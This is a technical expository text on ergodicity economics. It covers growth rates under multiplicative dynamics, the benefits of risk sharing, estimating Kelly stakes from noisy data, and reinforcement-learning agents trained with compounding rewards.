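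Peters and Klein call the average over a finite number of runs a partial-ensemble average. They proved that for any finite N its growth rate eventually falls to mu − sigma²/2, the rate of a single run. A larger N only delays the decline. An average can't exceed its largest member, and the largest of N Brownian motions grows only about as fast as √T, so its contribution to the growth rate, which is divided by T, goes to zero. The smallest member gives a lower bound in the same way.

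They also simulated groups of 1 to 1,024 runs with mu = 0.05 and sigma² = 0.2, so that expected wealth grows while single runs shrink. They recorded when the median group average first differed from the expected value by 1, the amount each run started with. For groups of N runs, the times fitted 9.46 + 3.88 ln N, or about 36 time units for 1,024 runs. The formula above gives 69 because it marks when the group no longer contains the runs that supply most of the mean. A gap of 1 at time 36 is only 16% of the expected value.

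Peters and Klein explain the early departure by approximating the typical gap, relative to the mean, as sigma√(T/N). The exact relative standard deviation is √((e^(sigma²T) − 1)/N), so the approximation is good only while sigma²T is well below 1, here the first few time units.

Adamou, Berman and Peters (2020) note that GDP per capita growth is an ensemble-average growth rate. If incomes follow random multiplicative growth, this rate is higher than the one each individual achieves in the long run. They recommend that governments publish both rates, and show that the difference between them yields a standard measure of income inequality, the mean logarithmic deviation. GDP per capita still describes something real, such as how much income a government can tax, but it can rise while most people's incomes fall.

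### Sharing after every round

Now suppose the players put their money together after each round and divide it equally before the next. Each still tosses their own coin. In a group of two, both players win with probability 1/4, one wins with probability 1/2, and neither wins with probability 1/4. After sharing, each player's wealth has been multiplied by 1.5, 1.05 or 0.6, so

g = (1/4) ln 1.5 + (1/2) ln 1.05 + (1/4) ln 0.6 = −0.0019.

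A third player adds enough diversification to make the growth rate positive.

| Players who share | Growth rate g per round | Typical wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0527 | 0.005 |
| 2 | −0.0019 | 0.82 |
| 3 | +0.0157 | 4.8 |
| 4 | +0.0244 | 11 |
| 10 | +0.0394 | 51 |
| 100 | +0.0479 | 120 |
| no limit | +0.0488 | 131.5 |

The wealth of three players who share and stake everything grows two and a half times as fast as that of a lone player with the growth-optimal stake. A hundred players who share typically end with about 120 times their starting wealth each, while a hundred who play separately typically average only a few times theirs. This is because, in each round, the luckiest separate player's whole fortune depends on one toss, while every fortune in the sharing group depends on a hundred.

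The same calculation works for geometric Brownian motion. If N members start a short period with equal wealth W, and member i gains W(mu dt + sigma dB_i), then after sharing each has gained

W (mu dt + (sigma/N)(dB_1 + … + dB_N)).

The sum of N independent Brownian changes has variance N dt and so a standard deviation of √N·√dt. Dividing by N leaves a volatility of sigma/√N. The drift is unchanged, and the growth rate of each member is

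g = mu − sigma²/(2N).

With 5% drift and 20% volatility, an investor's wealth grows at 3% a year alone, 4% in a pair and 4.8% in a group of ten. Adding the first partner gives half the maximum gain from sharing. With drift and volatility matched to the coin game, the formula gives growth rates of −0.051, −0.001 and +0.016 for one, two and three members, close to the exact figures.

Peters and Adamou (2022), in *The ergodicity solution of the cooperation puzzle*, use this formula to explain why living things share. Whenever two of them share, the better-off one gives something up, but in this model sharing raises the long-run growth rate of every member of the group, so those who share come to outnumber those who don't. The model doesn't need the further benefit to the giver that the usual explanations require, such as the recipient returning the favour or carrying the same genes, or the two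 achieving together what neither could alone. Peters and Adamou suggest that this could account for the first steps from single cells to multicellular life, when cell pairs were too simple to have gained any new function.

Sharing has no advantage in expected value, because expected wealth grows at the rate mu with or without it. Peters and Adamou (2015) add in *An evolutionary advantage of cooperation*, an earlier version of the paper, that by this criterion the luckier member even has a reason to leave. If two members hold y_1 and y_2 before sharing, with y_1 the larger, leaving raises the luckier member's expected wealth after time t from ((y_1 + y_2)/2)·e^(mu·t) to y_1·e^(mu·t).

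The idea that compounding favours cooperation is a little older. Yaari and Solomon (2008), in *Cooperation Evolution in Random Multiplicative Environments*, studied a process in which each step is a win or a loss. They found that cooperation emerges much more naturally under multiplicative dynamics than under additive ones, because additive dynamics require special conditions such as reward, punishment or reciprocity for cooperation to emerge.

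### Independent and shared risks

The growth formula relies on the members' outcomes being independent. If a single coin decided the outcome for all players, each would have 1.5 or 0.6 times their wealth both before and after sharing, and the growth rate would be −0.0527 whatever the size of the group. Economists call independent risks idiosyncratic and risks that affect everyone together aggregate.

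Most real risks fall in between. Suppose each pair of members has the same correlation rho between their fluctuations. Peters and Adamou show that the volatility after sharing is then

sigma × √((1 + (N − 1)rho)/N),

and that the growth rate approaches mu − rho·sigma²/2 as the group grows. So a very large group with correlation rho does only as well as 1/rho independent members. With a correlation of 0.5, a million members can't do better than two independent ones, and in the version of the coin game with continuous time their wealth would still shrink slightly.

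Groups thus benefit from members whose luck differs. If two members' fluctuations are exactly opposite, sharing removes the risk completely. Deirdre McCloskey reached the same expression in a 1976 study of English open fields, where peasants farmed scattered strips instead of one compact plot so that a local flood or blight wouldn't destroy a whole harvest.

### Geometric mean fitness

*On population growth in a randomly varying environment* (Lewontin and Cohen, 1969) considers a population whose growth factor varies at random from one generation to the next and is the same for everyone. It shows that the expected population size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one, because the geometric mean of the growth factors is lower than the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of a type of organism's growth factors, called its geometric mean fitness, is therefore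 a better guide to its long-run success in such an environment than the arithmetic mean.

If chance affects each organism independently, the arithmetic mean matters instead. Collins simulates a type in which a separate coin toss for each member sets its expected number of offspring at either 1.5 or 0.6, and compares it with a cautious type that always has exactly one. Starting from 10,000 individuals, the risk-takers grow by about 5% a generation and come to vastly outnumber the cautious type. When the risk-takers start from a single mutant, its line fails to spread in 70% of the simulations, but a line that survives its early generations soon has enough members to pool the risk.

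Reproduction spreads the risk in this simulation without any organism giving anything away, because each child of a lucky parent makes its own toss. The size of a lucky family therefore depends on many tosses in the next generation, rather than on a single toss as a lucky gambler's fortune does. When Collins instead lets one toss decide the fate of an entire family line in each generation, the simulation becomes the coin game again, and all the lines have died out after 1,000 generations.

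When all members of a population face the same risk, the population can grow faster in the long run if it hedges. Collins uses an example from the finance professor Andrew Lo, in which imaginary animals called tribbles each have three offspring and must breed either in a valley or on a plateau. In a sunny generation, which has a probability of 75%, all the young on the plateau die. In a rainy one, all the young in the valley die. Breeding in the valley gives the higher expected number of survivors, 2.25 per parent, but if all tribbles breed there, the first rainy generation wipes them out. Long-run growth is fastest, at a factor of 1.71 per generation, when 75% breed in the valley. Matching the split to the probabilities is also Kelly's rule for horse races.

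To explain why an individual would choose the plateau, Collins cites the biologist Alan Grafen, who measured success by an individual's share of the next generation. When 75% of tribbles breed in the valley and 25% on the plateau, the two choices have the same expected share. The plateau succeeds only a quarter of the time, but then only the tribbles there have surviving young, so each has three times the share that a successful valley breeder would have.

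Robson and colleagues state the distinction as two equivalences. When risks are independent, total wealth grows fastest under the choice that maximises expected wealth. A "wishful thinker", who distorts their beliefs to feel better but incurs a penalty equal to the relative entropy, would make the same choice. In the coin game, this person would believe that the coin lands heads 71% of the time. When risks are shared, the best choice for the population is the growth-optimal portfolio. This portfolio matches the average behaviour of someone who acquires imperfect information about the outcome before choosing, with a penalty that depends on how much the information reveals.

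Suppose the risk in the coin game is shared, with one coin deciding for everybody. In each round, a quarter of a very large population, chosen at random, stakes everything and the rest stake nothing. Total wealth is multiplied by 1.125 or 0.9, so it grows at 0.0062 a round, the rate of the growth-optimal stake. But each person's wealth shrinks in the long run by 0.013 a round, because they stake everything in a quarter of the rounds. Robson and colleagues assume a continuum of people, so some are always lucky enough to keep the total growing. A finite population would need to redistribute its wealth, as the children of a lucky parent do.

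Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that independent risks yield a higher growth rate than shared ones, so natural selection should make organisms more averse to shared risks. *Evolution, Heritable Risk, and Skewness Loving* (2020) adds a third kind of risk, in which a parent's fitness is correlated with its child's, and finds that it yields a higher growth rate than either of the others. This is because, much as in the two-state example, families with good luck keep it for longer and so compound it.

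*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (2021) finds that a population grows fastest if its members differ in how averse they are to shared risks but are all neutral towards independent risks.

### Where sharing fails

A member who does better than the others may have no reason to join. For two members, Peters and Adamou derive the condition under which the faster grower gains from sharing with the slower one:

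mu_1 − 3sigma_1²/4 < mu_2 − sigma_2²/4.

If both members have a volatility of 20% and the faster one has a drift of 5%, pooling raises the faster member's growth rate only if the slower member's drift is more than 3%. At a drift of exactly 3%, the slower member would grow at 1% alone, and the pair would grow at 3%, the same rate as the faster member alone.

Free riding is a greater difficulty. In a very large group that plays the coin game, a member who has just tossed heads can leave with 1.5 times their previous wealth instead of 1.05 times, a gain of 43%. If they then play alone and stake everything, they typically fall behind the remaining members after four rounds. If they use the growth-optimal stake, they typically fall behind after nine. Leaving therefore benefits someone who expects the game to end soon, and free riding brings a much larger benefit to someone who can repeatedly keep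 winnings and share losses without being caught.

Peters and Adamou propose that members refuse to deal with anyone who has cheated them before. They argue that detection doesn't have to be perfect, since a repeated cheat who faces some chance of expulsion each time will eventually be expelled. They don't discuss enforcement further because their aim is to explain why sharing is advantageous. The formula compares a group of sharers with people who play alone, so it doesn't show that sharers do better than cheats in the same group.

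Sharing also works better when it is frequent. Two players who share after every round of the coin game have a growth rate of −0.002. The rate falls to −0.004 if they share every second round, −0.014 if they share every tenth, and −0.033 if they share every hundredth. Even occasional sharing is much better than none, but the gap between the players' fortunes widens between sharings, and the richer player can lose money before sharing it.

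The model leaves out the cost of organising a group. A charge of 1.6% of the pot per round would cancel the growth of three players who share. For an investor with a volatility of 20%, sharing can add at most σ²/2, or 2 percentage points a year, to the growth rate. A scheme that costs more than 2% a year to run therefore leaves its members poorer in the long run than if they had invested alone, whatever its size.

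Most people can share only with those they know. *Cooperation dynamics in the networked geometric Brownian motion* (2019) studies members who pool resources with their neighbours in a network. If the members are identical, cooperation remains the only evolutionarily stable strategy on any network, although the network affects how well the population does. The paper notes that its model doesn't suit environments where space or resources limit growth. When members differ, *Evolution of cooperation in networked heterogeneous fluctuating environments* (2019) finds that the stability of cooperation depends on both the shape of the network and the rule members use to change their behaviour.

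## Estimating a growth rate from noisy, finite samples

Calculating a time-average growth rate g requires the odds, or the drift and volatility. Most decision-makers don't know these and have to estimate g from a record of past results. The obvious estimate is the growth rate of the recorded run, (1/T) ln(W_T/W_0), which is the average log growth factor. Its expected value is g for any T. If the rounds are independent, its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and g, is the standard deviation of ln X divided by √T, where X is the growth factor for one round. Halving the error takes a record four times as long.

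In the coin game at the growth-optimal stake, the standard error of the estimated growth rate after 100 rounds is 0.011, almost twice the true rate of 0.0062, and the estimate is negative in 31% of 100-round records. The standard error falls to the size of the growth rate after about 320 rounds, and to half that size after about 1,290.

The stake is just as hard to estimate. Suppose a player knows the payoffs but not how often the coin lands heads. If the share of heads is p, the growth-optimal stake is 4.5p − 2, which is 0.25 for a fair coin. If players each toss a fair coin 100 times and put the observed share into this formula, their estimates average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.225. About one player in seven sees 44 heads or fewer and concludes that the game isn't worth playing. Another one in seven sees 56 or more, stakes over half of their wealth from then on, and eventually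 loses almost all of it.

### Why drift is harder to measure than volatility

For geometric Brownian motion, the standard error of the estimated growth rate is sigma/√T, with T in years. With 20% volatility and a 25-year record, that is 4 percentage points, more than the 3% growth rate.

More frequent data don't improve the estimate of the growth rate, because the log changes sum to ln(W_T/W_0) and every value in between cancels. As *Optimal Stopping and Utility in a Simple Model of Unemployment Insurance* (2019) notes, the estimate uses only the last observed value, given the starting one. The volatility estimate does improve, because it uses the squares of the log changes, which don't cancel. The relative error of the estimated variance is about √(2/n) for n observations.

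| 25 years of data | Observations | Error in volatility (true value 20%) | Error in growth rate (true value 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 25 | ±2.8 points | ±4 points |
| Monthly | 300 | ±0.8 points | ±4 points |
| Daily | 6,300 | ±0.2 points | ±4 points |

The drift has the same error as the growth rate, since the two differ only by sigma²/2, which daily data pin down well.

This result is well known in finance from Merton's (1980) *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, a study of American share returns from 1926 to 1978. Merton calculated that a variance estimate from yearly data has about nineteen times the error of one from daily data over the same period. Since neither the mean nor the variance stays constant for decades, he concluded that estimates of expected return taken directly from the sample would be "almost useless".

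Finer sampling eventually stops improving volatility estimates too. A share's last trade of the day may happen an hour before the market closes, so a "daily" change may cover less than a day. For a share index, whose members last traded at different times, Merton estimated that the squared daily changes captured only about 59% of the true variance, and he corrected for this.

With a volatility of 20%, it takes about 178 years of data for a growth rate of 3% to be two standard errors above zero. Even then, half of all records would give an estimate below two standard errors, because the estimate is as likely to fall short of the true value as to exceed it. *Markets Are Not Random, They Are Hard to Predict* (Noguer i Alonso, 2026) gives the usual formula for how much data a test needs to detect a real effect 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. For this growth rate, the formula gives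 about 350 years. It takes less data to show that the drift is positive, and so that some investment is worthwhile. At the same volatility, a drift of 5% is two standard errors above zero after 64 years.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Any error in an investor's estimate of the drift, mu, carries over to the best leverage calculated from it, mu/sigma². After T years of data, the standard error of that leverage is 1/(sigma√T), which is 1.0 for 25 years and a volatility of 20%. If the true best leverage is 1.25, about 11% of such records give an estimate above 2.5, at which wealth shrinks in the long run, and another 11% give a negative estimate, which means betting on a fall.

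The growth lost follows from the parabola for leverage. If borrowing is free and cash earns nothing,

g(l) = g* − ½ sigma² (l − l*)²,

where l* is the best leverage and g* the growth rate it gives. If the estimate is right on average and the volatility is known, the expected value of (l − l*)² is the squared standard error, 1/(sigma²T). The expected loss is therefore

½ sigma² × 1/(sigma²T) = 1/(2T).

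The expected loss does not depend on drift or volatility. With 25 years of data, it is 2% a year, which reduces the expected growth rate from a maximum of 3.125% to 1.125%. With less than 16 years of data, the expected growth rate is negative. Simply holding the asset, without borrowing or estimating anything, gives 3% a year.

The same formula holds approximately for the coin game when T is large. After 100 tosses, the expected loss in growth rate is about 0.005 a round, compared with a maximum possible rate of 0.0062. With several assets whose fluctuations are independent, each asset adds 1/(2T) to the expected loss, so with ten assets and 25 years of data the expected loss is 20% a year.

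These figures assume that the investor never updates the estimate. An investor who keeps updating it loses 1/(2T) in expected log wealth in year T, and these losses add up to about half the logarithm of the ratio of the record's final length to its initial length. As the record grows from 25 years to 100, the total loss is ½ ln 4 = 0.69, or roughly a factor of two in wealth. The yearly loss shrinks towards zero, so the investor's time-average growth rate converges to the maximum. But the total loss keeps growing, so by Breiman's criterion an investor who knew the drift from the start would get ahead by an ever larger factor.

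*Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) studies the same problem for even-money bets on events with a probability close to one half. The gambler perceives the true edge plus a random error, stakes the Kelly fraction for the perceived edge, and doesn't bet if the perceived edge is negative. The growth lost to small errors increases with the square of the error. By the paper's formula, a gambler whose typical error is half the true edge keeps 76% of the maximum growth. If the typical error equals the true edge, the gambler keeps 24%, and if it is twice the true edge, the gambler's wealth shrinks.

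In the continuous model, overestimating the drift reduces growth as much as underestimating it by the same amount. For larger bets, overestimating is worse. Kelly's gambler, who wins 75% of even-money bets, should stake 50% of the bankroll, for a growth rate of 0.131 per bet. A gambler who believes the chance of winning is 55% stakes only 10%, and the growth rate falls to 0.045. One who believes it is 95% stakes 90%, and the growth rate falls to −0.094.

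### Short windows

Some methods estimate long-run growth by taking the geometric mean of the growth factors over a short window of N rounds and averaging the results over many windows. This gives an answer that is too high. The geometric mean of N factors is the product of their N-th roots, so for independent rounds its expected value is

(E[X^(1/N)])^N.

The expected geometric mean of X over a window of N periods is E[X] when N = 1 and falls towards e^g as N grows. Averaging over more windows of the same length does not remove the upward bias. When X varies little or N is large, the logarithm of the expected geometric mean is about g + v/(2N), where v is the variance of ln X.

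The bias also affects the choice of stake. The table shows the coin game for a player who picks the stake, between 0 and 1, that maximises the expected geometric mean over N rounds.

| Window N | Expected geometric mean when staking everything | Stake the player picks | Time-average growth rate at that stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.050 | 1 | −0.0527 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.31 | +0.0058 |
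| 10 | 0.959 | 0.28 | +0.0061 |
| no limit | 0.949 | 0.25 | +0.0062 |

With a window of two, the player correctly rejects staking everything but settles on a stake of 0.5, at which wealth doesn't grow in the long run. A window of five removes most of the damage. Sheng and Baumann use windows of two and five steps in their experiments with learning agents, though with a modified geometric mean.

Averaging logarithms instead of geometric means avoids the bias, because the expected value of ln X is g even for a single round. Using more rounds reduces the remaining noise, but it doesn't reduce the bias from averaging geometric means over short windows.

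### Losses that haven't happened yet

A standard error measures only the variation that appears in the record. Suppose a bet gains 0.4% in 999 rounds out of 1,000 and loses the whole stake in the remaining one. The chance that 100 rounds contain no loss is 0.999^100, or about 90%. In that case every recorded round gains 0.4%, so the estimated growth rate is 0.004 with a standard error of zero. The true growth rate for someone who stakes everything is minus infinity, as it was for Latané's red ticket.

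The bet is still a good one at a smaller stake of about 75% of wealth, which is growth-optimal, and wealth then grows at 0.0016 per round. But if the chance of losing the stake were one in 250, the bet would have a slightly negative expected return and the best stake would be zero. A hundred rounds are too few to distinguish the two cases, because two-thirds of such records would contain no loss even at one in 250. Even if the chance were 3%, about 5% of 100-round records would contain no loss.

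Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences from their model because squared error is the wrong measure for them. *Leverage and Uncertainty* (2016) adds such events to Kelly's formula. Large losses in the tail reduce the best stake and the growth rate, which can become negative for realistic values. The paper argues that no model can accurately estimate the size of the tail, so investors have to use their own judgement and may expect very different growth from the same bet.

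The logarithm gives large losses more weight and large gains less, and the reduced weight on gains can make a growth rate easier to estimate than an expected value. Hakobyan and Lototsky give an example in which the stake is multiplied each round by the square of a number drawn from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The expected return is infinite, so the average return in a record never settles. But a player who stakes half of their wealth each round has a growth rate of ln 2, or 0.69 per round, and the estimate is two standard errors above zero after about 28 rounds. They also note that if the average size of ln(1 + fR) is infinite, no long-run growth rate exists in the usual sense, and a longer record doesn't help.

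Zero and negative values have no logarithm, so a growth rate cannot be computed from them directly. Adding a constant to make every value positive changes the growth rates and can reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent's return goes from 10 to 20 in ten steps and another's goes from 100 to 150. The first has the higher growth rate, at 0.069 per step against 0.041. After adding 100 to every value, the first grows at 0.009 per step and the second at 0.022.

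### Conditions that persist or change

The square-root rule assumes independent rounds. If good and bad conditions last a long time, a record contains fewer independent observations than its length suggests. In the two-state example above, where calm spells average 5 years and turbulent spells 3⅓ years, it takes about 1,800 years of data for the overall growth rate of 0.018 to be two standard errors above zero. If the spells last ten times as long, it takes about 4,400 years, although the growth rate is the same.

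The conditions can also change. Merton divided 1926 to 1978 into four-year periods and found that the monthly variance of the American market was more than sixteen times higher in 1930–34 than in 1962–66. Annual volatility was about 46% in the first period and 11% in the second. With a drift of 5% and interest-free borrowing, the best leverage would have been 0.24 in the first and 3.9 in the second. Weighting each period by its variance instead of equally changed Merton's estimate of the market's expected excess return by 2.2 percentage points a year, even with 52 years of data.

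Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because old data may describe conditions that no longer exist. Suppose volatility is 20% and the drift typically changes by one percentage point from one year to the next. If we estimate the current drift by averaging the last T years, noise contributes 0.04/T to the variance of the error, and outdated information contributes 0.0001 × T/3. The total is smallest at about 35 years, where the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, about as large as a 5% drift. An investor with two centuries of data would therefore do best to average only the most recent 35 years or so.

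Picking the best of many options adds another bias. Noguer i Alonso notes that the best performer among many candidates owes part of its record to luck. If 100 strategies each have a true growth rate of zero and a volatility of 20%, the highest measured growth rate over 25 years will average about 10% a year. An agent that tries many policies and keeps the one with the highest estimated growth faces the same problem.

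### Staking less than the estimate suggests

The most common remedy for estimation error is to stake a fixed fraction of the estimated Kelly stake, often half. When the edge is small, staking a fraction c of the true growth-optimal stake keeps about 2c − c² of the maximum growth, so staking half keeps about three-quarters, as in the coin game. Staking less than the estimated Kelly stake lowers growth if the estimate is exactly right, but can raise it if the estimate is noisy.

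*The Axiomatic Trader* (2026) gives the best fraction as

s²/(s² + τ²),

where s² measures the strength of the true edge and τ² the noise in its estimate. In the 25-year example, s is the drift divided by the volatility, or 0.25, and τ² is 1/T, or 0.04. The best fraction is therefore 0.0625/0.1025, or 61%. If the noise is as strong as the edge, the best fraction is one half, and staking the full estimate gives an expected growth rate of zero.

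| Policy, with 25 years of data | Expected growth rate per year |
|---|---|
| Best leverage, if the investor knew it | 3.1% |
| Full estimated leverage | 1.1% |
| Full estimate, but never betting on a fall | 1.5% |
| Half the estimate | 1.8% |
| 61% of the estimate | 1.9% |
| Half the estimate, but never betting on a fall | 2.0% |
| Leverage of 1, ignoring the data | 3.0% |

The rule against betting on a fall follows Merton, who argued that the market's expected excess return must be positive, since otherwise nobody would hold shares, and that estimates should reflect this. The last row does best only because a leverage of 1 happens to be close to the true optimum, and an investor couldn't learn that from the data.

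How much a gambler gains by allowing for estimation error depends on how noisy the estimate is. Aldous and Bruss report that in preliminary work they found it hard to improve on the growth rate of a gambler who makes no such allowance. But in their model, a gambler whose typical error equals the edge keeps 60% of the maximum growth by halving every stake, compared with 24% without halving. Halving increases growth when the typical error is more than about three-fifths of the edge and reduces it when the error is smaller, but a gambler who doesn't know the edge doesn't know which case applies.

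### Shrinking the estimate

Rising and Wyner (2012), in *Partial Kelly Portfolios and Shrinkage Estimators*, show that staking a fraction of the estimate is the same as correcting the estimate itself. Statisticians often improve a noisy estimate by moving it part of the way towards a fixed value, which they call shrinkage. If an investor replaces the estimated mean return with

α × (safe interest rate) + (1 − α) × (estimated mean),

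and then stakes the full Kelly amount, the result is exactly a fraction 1 − α of the Kelly portfolio for the original estimate. Choosing a fraction therefore amounts to choosing how much to shrink, and for that there is a formula. For a single asset, the best α is the variance of the estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the squared excess return. In the 25-year example this is 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0025) = 0.39, which gives the same fraction of 61%.

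The practical version of the formula drops the variance from the denominator, which makes little difference with plenty of data but gives α = 0.64 here. It also has to use the estimated return in place of the true one. If the estimate is 9% instead of 5%, α falls to 0.20, so the formula shrinks too little just when the estimate is too high. Even so, shrinking reduces the investor's leverage from 2.25 to 1.8 and raises the growth rate from 1.1% to 2.5%.

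Rising and Wyner tested the method in 1,000 trials, each with simulated returns based on 25 randomly chosen large American shares. Portfolios with a shrunk mean and an estimated covariance matrix, which describes how the shares move together, lost far less growth than portfolios with the raw mean and the true covariance matrix. They conclude that fractional Kelly strategies do well in practice mainly because they reduce estimation error.

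Han, Yu and Mathew (2019), in *Shrinkage estimation of Kelly portfolios*, found a second error. According to Hakobyan and Lototsky's summary, when log returns are normally distributed, putting sample estimates into the Kelly formula gives stakes that are too large on average. Part of the reason is that the formula divides by the variance, so underestimating the variance raises the stake by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. The excess from this effect is about 9% with 25 yearly returns on one asset, and about 55% with 60 monthly returns on 20 assets. Han and colleagues derived one estimator that removes the bias and another that minimises the expected loss of growth. In their simulations, the estimator that minimises expected loss did best, followed by the unbiased estimator and then the uncorrected sample estimate.

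An investor who shrinks the estimate and then halves the stake corrects for the same error twice. In the 25-year example, this lowers expected growth from 1.9% to 1.4% a year. *The Axiomatic Trader* describes this as a mistake in the safe direction.

By Merton's formula, a person with a relative risk aversion of 2 would also stake half the Kelly amount, and *Partial-Kelly Strategies and Expected Utility* shows that this is a good approximation for bets with a small edge. Someone who halves the stake because the odds are uncertain therefore behaves much like someone who knows the odds and dislikes risk, and an observer can't tell from their choices alone which reason applies.

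Reducing all stakes by the same fraction cannot correct an estimate that favors the wrong side of a bet. *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) describes a trader who bets on both sides of a sports match and puts more money on the unprofitable side. Halving all the stakes leaves the trader's wealth at a standstill because the split between the two sides is still wrong.

### Hedging with options

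An investor can buy options to protect against a wrong estimate instead of staking less. Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki (2025), in *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options*, study a share whose price is multiplied each period by either u or 1/u, with equal probability, while a safe bond pays 5%. If u is 1.5, the growth-optimal investor puts 20% of their wealth in the share, and that wealth grows at 0.0520 per period. An investor who mistakenly believes u is 3 puts in 46%, and their wealth grows at 0.0467, less than the bond's 0.0488.

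The hedge uses put options, which pay out when the share price falls below an agreed level. Lillo and colleagues prove that options add nothing if the investor has the right value of u, because the best portfolio with options has the same payoffs as the best portfolio without them. With the wrong value, the payoffs differ. A portfolio that buys many puts does better if the share moves more than the investor expected, and one that sells puts does better if the share moves less.

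Since the investor doesn't know the direction of the error, they split their wealth equally between one portfolio of each kind and don't rebalance between the two. After n periods, they have at least half of what the better portfolio would have produced from all the money, so their growth rate is at most (ln 2)/n below the better one. This bound is 0.139 per period after 5 periods and about 0.002 after 300. In simulations, the mixture didn't beat its two components over 5 periods, but it matched the better one over 300.

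Lillo and colleagues write that the mixture fully eliminates estimation risk in the long run. But their model fixes the probability of a rise at one half and varies only the size of the moves, which frequent data measure well. If the investor is right about u but wrong about the probability, the portfolios with and without options have identical payoffs, so the hedge doesn't help. The gains also depend on the options being priced with the investor's mistaken value of u. Sellers who knew the true value would charge accordingly. The method also requires selling options or buying them with borrowed money, which many investors can't do.

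Splitting wealth also works without options. If an investor puts half their money at a leverage of 0.5 and half at 1.5, and never moves money between the two, their wealth grows in the long run at the better of the two rates. In the example with 5% drift and 20% volatility, this is 3% a year, and the investor doesn't need to estimate the drift. Over 25 years, though, the split can lower the growth rate by up to (ln 2)/25, or 2.8 percentage points a year, compared with holding only the better leverage.

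## Learning agents whose rewards compound

An agent that doesn't know the odds can also learn a policy by trial and error, without first estimating a drift or a volatility. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. The usual objective is to maximize the expected total reward. Most algorithms multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less.

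In the coin game, the natural reward is the change in wealth. These changes add up to W_T − W_0, so the usual objective amounts to maximising expected wealth, which the agent does by staking everything.

### PPO on the coin game

Algorithms estimate the expected total from a limited number of episodes, so they might not find this ruinous policy. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, tested this with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that shifts the policy in small steps toward actions that earned more than expected. The agent started with 100 and chose what fraction f of its wealth to stake each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with default settings, then ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

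The median run ended with 0.00025 and the mean was 115. The median implies a growth rate of −0.013 per round, a slower loss than the −0.053 of a player who stakes everything, but still ruinous. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,000. They explain that a few training episodes had enormous gains, which led the algorithm to value risky stakes highly.

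### Why average-reward learning doesn't help

Average-reward learning is a variant that maximises the long-run average reward per step. It sounds like a time average, but it takes the expected value first. In the coin game, the expected average gain over T rounds is

W_0 × ((1 + 0.05f)^T − 1)/T,

which is largest at f = 1 for every T. As T grows, it goes to infinity for any positive stake, so the limit can't even rank the stakes. In their 2026 survey, Baumann and colleagues conclude that average-reward learning wouldn't solve the problem.

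Leaving out the expectation doesn't solve the problem either. The average gain per round along one run is (W_T − W_0)/T. A player who starts with $100 and stakes everything can lose only $100 in total, however many rounds they play, so their average gain tends to zero, the same value as for someone who never plays.

| Measure, starting with $100 | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in the first round | 0 | $1.25 | $5 |
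| Long-run average gain per round in one run | 0 | infinite | 0 |
| Expected change in ln W per round | 0 | +0.0062 | −0.0527 |

Only the last row ranks the three stakes by how fast wealth grows, and it is an expected value.

### Rewarding the change in log wealth

If the reward for each round is ln W_t − ln W_(t−1) instead of W_t − W_(t−1), the rewards add up to ln(W_T/W_0). Their expected total is T × g(f), which peaks at the growth-optimal stake of 0.25. Discounting doesn't change the best stake, because every round adds the same expected amount, so the expected discounted total over an endless game is g(f)/(1 − γ). With this reward, an ordinary algorithm that maximises expected total reward therefore has an objective that is highest at the growth-optimal stake.

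Baumann and colleagues retrained PPO with this reward. The median run now ended with 5,645 and the mean was 15,883. A constant stake of 0.10 would give a median of about 5,400 and a mean of about 14,700, while a stake of 0.25 would give a median of about 49,800, so the agent seems to have staked much less than 0.25. Some of their other agents got stuck at a stake of zero. The objective peaks at the right stake, but the growth rate is so small compared with the noise of each toss that an algorithm can easily stop short of it.

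Replacing raw gains with log gains also works in tasks with several states, as long as each round's growth factor depends only on the state, the action and chance. The state-weighted formula for g is a long-run average reward, with mu_i − sigma_i²/2 as the reward in state i. Average-reward learning therefore maximises g when the rewards are log gains, though it fails on raw gains.

### Decision processes with multiplied rewards

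Computer scientists have also studied decision processes in which the rewards along a path multiply. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the expected product and the expected logarithm favour different policies. The agent chooses once between two actions. Action b multiplies its wealth by 4 and ends the process. Action a doubles its wealth, and after each doubling there is a 2/5 chance of another; otherwise the process ends.

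| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 6 | 4 |
| Expected logarithm, base 2 | 5/3 | 2 |
| Typical factor over many repetitions | 3.17 | 4 |

Action a leaves the agent with less than action b 60% of the time, the same amount 24% of the time, and more 16% of the time. Action a's higher expected product comes from rare, long series of doublings. An agent that faced this choice repeatedly would do better with b.

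The expected product can be infinite even when the process ends with probability 1. For example, if wealth triples at each step and the process continues with probability 1/2 after each one, it lasts two steps on average. Each further step is half as likely to be reached but triples wealth, so the expected product diverges. The expected logarithm is finite, at 2 ln 3.

The order of the limits matters in these processes too. Baier and colleagues describe a plant population that grows by 30% in good years and shrinks by 25% in bad ones, which are equally likely. Its expected size after n years is 1.025^n times the starting size, which grows without bound. But they define the reward of an endless path as the limit of the product of its yearly growth factors. This limit is zero for almost every path, because 1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975 is less than 1, so its expected value is also zero.

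The logarithm also makes the computation easier, because algorithms can find the policy with the best expected sum in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For the expected product, Baier and colleagues prove that polynomial memory is enough, and that polynomial time is enough when the process is certain to end.

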